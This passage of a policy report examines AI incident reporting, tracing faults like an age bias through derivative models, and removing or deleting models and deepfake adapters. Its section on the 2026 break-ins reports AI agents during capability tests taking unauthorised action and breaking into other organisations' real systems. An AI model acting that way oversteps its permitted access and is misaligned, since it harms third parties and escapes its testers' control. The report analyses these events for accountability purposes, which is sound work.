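Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the Article 73 duty to report incidents as in force since 2 August 2026. But the duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, and recruitment software does not count as high-risk until the postponed rules start in December 2027. Until then, the European firm probably doesn't have to report anything, and it may not have to afterwards either. The exemption for systems already on the market covers the Act's duties generally, so it seems to include incident reports as well as testing and documentation. If Cedar's design never changed significantly, it could treat applicants unfairly for years without its provider having to file a report.

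Article 55 applies now, and its definition of a serious incident includes indirect harm. If Alder's age penalty led Cedar to discriminate, Alder's developer might have to tell the AI Office about it. But the developer can report only what it knows, and it may never have heard of Cedar. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI companies and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described a way of tracing their models or outputs downstream.

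Elsewhere, deadlines vary too much to compare. Across 20 jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that impose or recommend a duty to report serious incidents. Only six set a definite period: six hours in two Indian guidelines on cyber incidents, 72 hours for problems with generative AI in Brazil's courts, and staged periods in three EU texts. The others use words such as "promptly", rely on the timing of an older reporting system, leave the period to future rules or give none. An authority would struggle to prove that a company had failed to report "promptly". Of the 27 provisions, 19 state no consequence for failing to report.

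*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists only the EU and California as having mandatory reporting specific to AI as of May 2026. It omits Brazil's rule for its courts, but the list is about right for companies that build models, since Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force for those companies in any jurisdiction they studied outside the EU.

### What the forms record

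In September 2025 the European Commission asked for comments on a draft reporting form for Article 73 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the system's EU database number, name, purpose, catalogue number, serial number, batch number, and software and firmware versions. It also has a field marked "Model". This probably means a product model rather than an AI model, because it sits beside the catalogue number and the form elsewhere refers to the "manufacturer". The European firm could fill in every field correctly without mentioning Birch.

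The firm might mention Birch in the free-text sections, where it has to describe what went wrong and, in its final report, the possible root causes. An official who read the whole report could then follow up on the mention. Software searching thousands of reports for a shared model would have more trouble, especially if one firm wrote "Birch 1.0" and another wrote "our language model supplier".

The form also has a field for the estimated number of users affected. Cedar's users are employers, so the firm could truthfully enter "1" for a fault that harmed 400 applicants.

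A report about Alder would go on a different form. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), leaves incidents with general-purpose models to Article 55. The Commission issued a separate template for those incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Reports about a model and reports about the products built on it would therefore first go to different offices, on forms with different fields.

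Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a form that would work better. It requires a model name and version, and reporters can repeat those fields for every system that may have contributed. It has boxes for recruitment and for discrimination, counts affected people who are not users, and lets the reporter mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. But it has no field for a model's parent. A careful reporter could list Birch and Alder as contributing systems, but many would list only the product they encountered. The form needs a field for the parent's name, version and hash, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer.

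Agents need a fuller record, because a model's name may point investigators to the wrong part. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- System factors are choices that stay the same from one use to the next, such as training data, training methods, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
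- Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. They come immediately before the harm and usually result from the other two.

To tell these apart, an investigator needs logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues want companies to include some of this in their reports and give the rest to investigators who ask. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change to Grok's standing instructions. An entry that gave only the model's name would have led readers to suspect its weights and every product that shared them.

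If Cedar logged its instructions and Birch's output for each application, investigators could see whether the age penalty was already in Birch's scores or was added afterward. Those logs would contain applicants' personal data, so the firm should keep them for a fixed period and release them only to investigators. The parent model's identity is much less sensitive and belongs in the first report.

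### One fault in five products

Suppose it is 2028, the age penalty does come from Alder's weights, and it has survived in five products. None of the European products is exempt from the AI Act.

| Product | Who uses it | What it runs on | Where a report would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Employer in Lyon | Birch | French authority |
| Elm | Insurer in Paris | Alder, with new instructions | French authority |
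| Hazel | Hospital group in Munich | A quantised copy of Birch | German authority |
| Maple | Retailer in Ohio | Birch | No AI-specific authority |
| Rowan | University in Texas | A merge of Alder and another model | No AI-specific authority |

The provider of Cedar files a report under that name and, after investigating, blames "bias in a third-party model". The provider of Elm blames its own instructions, because it changed them shortly before the first complaint. Both reports reach the French authority, where an official might notice two recruitment tools with the same fault in one year. The official would then have good reason to ask both companies what their tools run on, but nothing on the form would prompt them to.

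The German authority receives the report on Hazel. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, so the Commission would have all three European reports and be the body best placed to connect them. But the reports would be filed under three different names, Cedar, Elm and Hazel, by three companies with different explanations.

The American cases might not reach any incident authority. SB 53 does not cover age bias, and it does not bind Ohio or Texas. An applicant in Ohio could bring a discrimination claim against the retailer, and if a newspaper covered the claim, someone might add it to the AI Incident Database under "Maple". The university in Texas might quietly stop using Rowan. Alder's developer would receive no report of either case unless someone wrote to it.

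Each company may also have too little evidence on its own to notice a problem. Suppose each of the five compares 50 pairs of similar applicants and finds that the older one ranks lower in 29. Even if the product were fair, chance would produce at least 29 such pairs about 16% of the time, so few companies would think the result worth reporting. Together, the five have 145 such pairs out of 250, and chance would produce at least that many only about 0.7% of the time.

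An authority can combine the figures this way only if it knows which products share a parent model. If it also included 45 fair recruitment tools with 50 pairs each, the older applicant would typically rank lower in 1,270 of 2,500 pairs. A result at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so the authority would probably miss the pattern. Even if it grouped the products correctly, an authority that repeated the calculation for 150 parent models would expect about one false alarm at the 0.7% level, so it should respond with a re-test and not a penalty.

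Gomez and colleagues propose an eight-step procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response. In one step, officials check whether an incident shares a root cause with others from the same period and, if it does, assess the group as a whole. The researchers tried the procedure on ten cases, including the sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. Officials who looked at each image separately would have rated it too minor to escalate, but the images qualified for escalation as a group.

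The rule draws on EU financial law, which requires banks and similar firms to combine related computer failures that have the same root cause. That precedent only partly covers Alder, because a bank knows about all its own failures and can look for a common cause, whereas the five reports on Alder come from different companies. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in the 20 jurisdictions they studied covers only what one organisation controls, and that none creates a body to put the reports together. International comparisons may not reveal this gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries' incident reporting on six points, including near misses and the sharing of information between institutions, but a country could meet all six without being able to match two reports to one model.

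An age penalty also suits incident forms badly because it has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for mild harms that continue across a large population. They suggest treating these as banks treat fraud, by agreeing on a tolerable level and acting when losses exceed it. They also argue that the useful trigger is an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution. That trigger could miss Alder's penalty, which has been there from the start and might never change. Authorities should instead set a fixed limit on the gap between older and younger applicants, and require a report from any provider whose product exceeds it.

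### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that in July the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 such events in ten test runs.

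Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it said that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models access to the real internet. Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported break-ins by Google's model in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

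Some of these disclosures gave the public a more precise name to search for than others. Anthropic identified the model in one case as Claude Mythos 5. CNN's headline gives only the company, and The Indian Express's gives Gemini, a family with many versions. A business that uses Gemini could not tell from that headline whether the case involved the version it had bought.

None of the AI laws in the table clearly required the companies to go public, since the reports they require go to authorities. It is also doubtful that most of them required a report at all:

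- **Article 73** covers high-risk systems on the EU market, not a developer's tests of a general-purpose model.
- **Article 55** would apply if a break-in had led to serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, for instance because the model had obtained personal data. A break-in that did neither would probably not count.
- **SB 53** would require a report of harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's cases appear to fall far short of this. The clause on deception probably does not apply to them either, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.
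- **The RAISE Act** uses the same definition as SB 53 and had not yet taken effect.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is broader than the Act, because its reporting timetable includes serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, so they may have had to tell the AI Office about their cases. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The AI Office does not have to publish the reports it receives.

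If a model broke into a company's systems, the company might itself have to report a data breach, within 72 hours in the EU. But that report would describe the data the company lost. The company might not know that the intruder was an AI model, let alone which one.

The disclosures are also hard to add up. Anthropic's four cases leave out one that the British institute's testers reported. The institute also counts events within test runs, while Anthropic counts incidents. Someone who wanted to know how often Claude models had done this could easily count one event twice or miss it. A shared reference number for each event would prevent both errors if the tester and the developer both used it.

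A model's name would not be enough to explain what happened either. In the terms Ezell and colleagues use, Anthropic's configuration mistake was a contextual factor, and the models made a cognitive error when they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Another developer using the same test software could make the same configuration mistake with an unrelated model. A report should identify the test environment as well as the model, so other developers can check their own environments before the next test.

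### Shared identifiers and near misses

Fairly simple changes would fix the linking problem. Every incident form should have fields for the model's name, version and hash, and for the same details of its parent, and every authority should use the same identifier for the same model. Even partial answers would help. If the providers of Cedar and Hazel knew only that they used Birch, their two reports would still match, and the authorities could ask Birch's vendor where Birch came from. They would then find Elm by searching for Alder.

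Companies that want to hide their suppliers from competitors could name the parent model in confidence, and the public record could show how many products with a reported fault share a parent. Once an authority has confirmed the fault by testing, it should publish the parent's name, because customers of other products built on it need to know. Marking each link to a parent as "reported", "tested" or "confirmed" on the same form could protect suppliers from careless accusations.

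Overload is a harder problem, particularly if authorities also want reports of near misses. Gomez and colleagues report that OpenAI estimates about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No authority could read half a million individual reports a week. For such widespread harms, companies should report regular totals in agreed categories. OpenAI's categories currently differ from those Anthropic uses for related harms, so an authority could not add up their totals.

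For single events, an authority could limit near-miss reports to those that reveal a fault likely to exist in other products. A recruiter who caught one odd ranking would not need to report it, but a provider that traced the ranking to Birch's weights would, because other companies use Birch. Identifiers would also reduce the work, since an official could handle five reports about Alder as one case.

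Companies have wide discretion over near misses, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report them. Under the EU's code of practice, a near miss matters mainly if the developer has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. South Korea's voluntary guidance for finance is stricter, because concern that a systemic incident may occur is enough to trigger a report. A developer that judges the importance of its own near misses has an incentive to play them down.

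Fear of liability will make many companies interpret any reporting duty narrowly. The Commission has tried to reassure them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the draft form for high-risk systems has a similar disclaimer. But if a report reaches a court, a victim's lawyer can still use the facts in it.

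*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies protection from liability, or credit with regulators, for disclosing near misses. Aviation has a long-standing model, since international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. India's guidelines likewise propose a national AI incident database where reporting carries no threat of penalty.

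This protection makes sense for near misses, because nobody has suffered harm and other companies may learn from them. Extending it to compensation for harm would be unfair, since a company could then discriminate for years and escape its victims' claims by filing a report. The protection should also end if the company knows about a fault and does nothing. A modest fine for each report a company should have filed but didn't would give it a reason to use the protected route.

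Authorities also need reports from people outside the company. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Automated monitoring is even less likely to catch an unfair ranking, because the software appears to be working normally. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends public support for independent databases, which could help authorities check what companies tell them.

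The woman in Lyon can already complain to an authority under the AI Act, but she would have to know that the employer used Cedar, and the authority would have little to compare her complaint with. If Cedar's record listed Birch and Alder as its parents, an official could search for both and find the complaints about Elm and Hazel, and perhaps the researchers' original test. Three similar complaints would give the authority a good reason to demand the paired-CV test that she cannot run herself, though they would not prove that Cedar had treated her unfairly.

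## Withdrawing a model and its copies

Once an official has matched several complaints to Alder and a test has confirmed the fault, the next step is to stop the harm. EU law distinguishes two ways to do this. A withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers. A recall gets existing customers to return it or stop using it, or disables it for them. Both suit a hosted agent such as Cedar, because the European firm runs it on its own servers, but they do little about weights that thousands of strangers have saved.

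| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a hosted service | The company that runs it, or an authority or court that can order the company to | All use of that service | The same model on other hosts, and any downloaded copies |
| Remove a file from a download site | The site or the uploader | New downloads from that page | Copies on other sites and on people's computers |
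| Order a company to delete a model | A regulator or court with power over the company | The company's own use and sale of the model | Copies that the company has already passed on |
| Reach a downloaded copy | Whoever has the copy, or a court or police force that finds them | Use of that copy | Every other copy |

Disabling a feature can fail if people can still reach it another way. In January 2026 X, the social network that hosts Grok, announced changes to limit the spread of fake intimate images. Politico found that the changes did not apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). An authority that orders a company to disable a feature should therefore test every way of reaching it.

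### Civitai and Hugging Face

Image models are a good test of what removing files can achieve. People share these models on the website Civitai. Many are LoRA adapters that make an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion draw one particular person.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". The first appeared in November 2022, and by December 2024 users were adding almost 2,400 a month. People had downloaded the models 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a smaller set of about 2,000 models of real people that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women.

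The Oxford researchers studied names, tags and descriptions but generated no images, so they could not say how many of the models produced sexual pictures. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy", and some descriptions mentioned training on explicit photographs. Someone could make such a model with as few as 20 pictures of the celebrity, 15 minutes and a good home computer.

Civitai's rules at the time prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site, but not models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by choosing a harmless example picture. Hugging Face's stricter rules prohibited any content published without the consent of the people it represented, but the researchers found almost 200 models of real people there. Civitai did enforce its rules on children, blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child sexual abuse material, and the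 researchers found no models for making photorealistic pictures of minors. Hawkins and colleagues take this as a sign that removal can work if a site looks for banned models itself instead of waiting for complaints.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. It cited new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Payment companies have no formal role in regulating AI, but they helped get these models off the site, which its own rules had not done.

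404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models, all previously on Civitai, to Hugging Face. Unaltered copies are easy to recognise because both sites publish a hash for each file. Civitai could give Hugging Face the hashes of every file it bans, and Hugging Face could reject those files automatically. Altered copies would have different hashes, so Hugging Face would have to compare weights to catch them.

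The 5,000 copies equal about 15% of the celebrity models the Oxford researchers had counted. The ban therefore probably made most of these models harder to find, at least for a while, though some will have moved to places no journalist has searched. The ban could not affect the 14.9 million earlier downloads.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* pointed out that Hugging Face executives had called for an end to non-consensual deepfake pornography. A year later, in July 2026, the European research group AI Forensics reported that 7 of the 9 most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) adds that only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger sample.

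These tools were Spaces, apps that run on Hugging Face's website, so the company can switch them off for everyone. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, to the media regulator Arcom, and to Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content. The Commission said it was examining the findings, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

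### The EU ban on "nudifiers"

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found deepfake pornography linked to 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women. Most laws on fake intimate images deal with the images rather than the models that make them. The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline, according to the paper. But removing an image does nothing about the model, which can make another in seconds.

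Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also prohibited some systems that generate sexual or intimate material. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

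The rules in the European Union's amending regulation depend on what a company does with a system:

- Nobody may market a system whose purpose is to make such material. If a system is for making intimate images of consenting people, the provider needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.
- A provider of any other system must have reasonable safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". Examples include filters, training the model to refuse, and detecting abuse. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.
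- A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight image model and sells it as a photo editor has to check its own version. Fine-tuning may have weakened the original developer's safeguards, and whether the ban applies depends on what the system will produce.

Many cases will depend on what counts as a "significant" modification. If training an adapter for 15 minutes is insignificant, the developer of almost any open-weight image model could be responsible for what strangers add to it. But an app's provider could offer a menu of ready-made adapters and blame its customers if loading one is significant. A sensible rule would treat training an adapter as significant and loading one as insignificant, so that the duty falls on whoever trains adapters or offers them in an app. The Commission is consulting on draft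 guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The ban may miss much of what happened on Civitai. It applies to AI systems, and an adapter is a file that does nothing until someone loads it into a model. "Placing on the market" means supplying something as part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads adapters for free may fall outside the ban. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who makes such pictures at home is probably not breaking the AI Act, although they may be committing a crime under other laws. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover both the misuse of open-weight models and the "gateway" sites that direct visitors to nudifying apps.

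A provider that learns people are getting around its safeguards must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. Developers can't correct copies that people have already downloaded, so the law requires least of the developers whose copies are hardest to reach. A law can't sensibly require the impossible, but this limit is a reason to expect more testing from those developers before they publish.

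App stores and advertisers may be easier to reach. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026), the European Commission is pressing Apple, Google and Meta to explain what they are doing to curb these tools.

### Orders to delete a model

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has several times made companies delete models as well as the data used to build them. The best-known case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever.

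In 2017 Everalbum added a feature that used face recognition to group users' photos by the people in them. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on, but that it was on by default for most users, who could not switch it off until April 2019. The company also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public data to train face-recognition models, and it sold the resulting technology to other businesses. It kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, although it had promised to delete them.

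Everalbum settled with the FTC in January 2021, and the FTC made the order final that May. The order required the company to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the face data it had derived without users' consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data. The company had 90 days to delete the models and had to confirm the deletion under oath.

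The words "in whole or in part" meant that Everalbum could not keep a model by fine-tuning it on lawful photos, because the new version would still be partly based on the old data. Renaming would not have helped either, since the order named the company as both Everalbum and Paravision, the name it used for its face-recognition business. But the order alone could not make other people delete copies they already had, and it is hard to prove that a company has kept no backup.

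In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC's order required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. The case is closer to Alder's because the FTC objected to what the system did to people as well as to how the company got its data.

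Such orders are easiest to justify when the unlawful data is central to the model. If a developer trained a large language model on a trillion words and obtained a few thousand of them unlawfully, deleting the whole model would be disproportionate. A regulator would probably order something less drastic, such as retraining the model without the data or showing by testing that the data no longer affects it. The regulator should also require a list of everyone who received a copy, since the developer needs it to tell them to delete their copies.

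### Removing Chinese models from American products

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the chairmen behind the House report of November 2026, compare Chinese AI models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee had warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

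Smalley interprets the report as a warning that removing Chinese models would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee are a little more careful. They use "years" and "billions" for foreign technology in general. For products that contain a derivative of a Chinese model, they predict that replacement "can take months of work" and that finding the derivatives will be far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

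The two estimates are compatible. A company that knows where it uses Qwen could probably switch to another model and re-test its products within months. Replacing Qwen across the whole economy would take much longer, because many companies do not know which models their suppliers use. The committees examined three companies closely, which is enough to show that the problem exists but not to estimate how long it would take to remove Qwen nationwide.

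The 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials, a standard for model provenance, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a programme to build American open-weight alternatives. They also include a ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work and for sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The bill of materials would help with removing a model for any reason, including an age penalty in an American model. The bar is less precise, because it would exclude a Chinese derivative that had passed every test and would not affect people outside the law's reach. The foreword describes break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model, and no American procurement rule could have taken that model away.

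### The cost of blocking a whole family

A download site that learned of a fault in Alder could remove every model descended from it. This would be quick and need no testing, but it could do a lot of damage. Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to longform.social's account of *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the USCC, a US congressional commission on China. Removing them all would remove some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, as well as any versions built to correct a fault.

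Judging by the Oxford study, a site that removed every Stable Diffusion variant would delete about nine apparently harmless models for each one it had reason to worry about. Of the 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants that the researchers labelled, about 90% were neither models of real people nor openly sexual. For the newer Flux family, the share was about 69%. Some uploaders probably disguised what their models were for, so the true shares may be lower.

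A site could instead weigh the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a derivative still has the fault, $h$ the weekly harm that blocking a faulty model would prevent, and $c$ the weekly cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking a model until someone tests it does more good than harm if

$$p\,h>(1-p)\,c\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p>\frac{c}{c+h}$$

If leaving a faulty derivative up does 99 times as much harm as blocking a sound one, the site should block any derivative with more than a 1% chance of having the fault. If the two harms are equal, it should block a derivative only when the fault is more likely than not.

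An adapter that makes sexual pictures of a named woman without her consent has no harmless use worth protecting, so $c$ is close to zero and a site should remove copies on sight. By contrast, many of Alder's derivatives might translate text or write code, where a bias against older applicants would do little damage. A warning on the pages of those derivatives would be enough, while any sold for recruitment should have to pass a re-test. The same fault can therefore justify different action against two models with identical weights if they have different uses.

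### How an appeal could work

Sites already make questionable removals. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that Hugging Face removed models that imitated the Chinese president's voice but left up similar models of the American president. A site that had to give reasons for each removal would find such inconsistencies harder to defend.

EU law provides some of what an appeal needs. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to explain removals, and all but the smallest platforms must let users complain for free for at least six months. A provider facing an order under the AI Act normally has at least ten working days to respond before the authority decides. For models, the process could work as follows:

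1. The site tells the uploader which finding it relies on, which parent model it thinks the upload came from, and whether the evidence is a hash, a fingerprint or the uploader's own description.
2. The site blocks downloads but keeps the file, so that it can restore the model and testers can examine it.
3. The uploader can argue that the model has a different parent, that the fault has gone, or that the fault does not matter for the model's purpose.
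4. An independent tester runs the re-test. A commercial vendor pays for it, but hobbyists get a free automated version.
5. If the model passes, the site restores it and links the result to its hash, so that other sites can accept the same result without another test.

For most faults, the uploader should get a hearing before the model is blocked, but a model that makes sexual images of real people should be blocked before the hearing, because each extra day allows more downloads that nobody can undo. The person depicted should also be able to appeal if a site refuses to remove a model. On platforms that must handle complaints, the Digital Services Act already gives this right to anyone who reported the content.

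The main weakness of this process is the number of cases. If a site automatically blocked every model that a fingerprinting tool matched with Alder, it could face tens of thousands of appeals from people whose models are unrelated to it. A person should therefore review matches before a site acts on them, starting with the most downloaded models.

In the invented chain, the European firm could switch Cedar off within an hour, and the US vendor could stop selling Birch and ask its customers to delete their copies. Alder's developer could replace the download with a corrected version and publish the old file's hash with a warning, but people who already had Alder could keep using it. These steps alone would not help the woman in Lyon, because Cedar has already ranked her near the bottom. The employer would also have to find the applications that Cedar ranked while it ran on Birch and have someone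 read them again.
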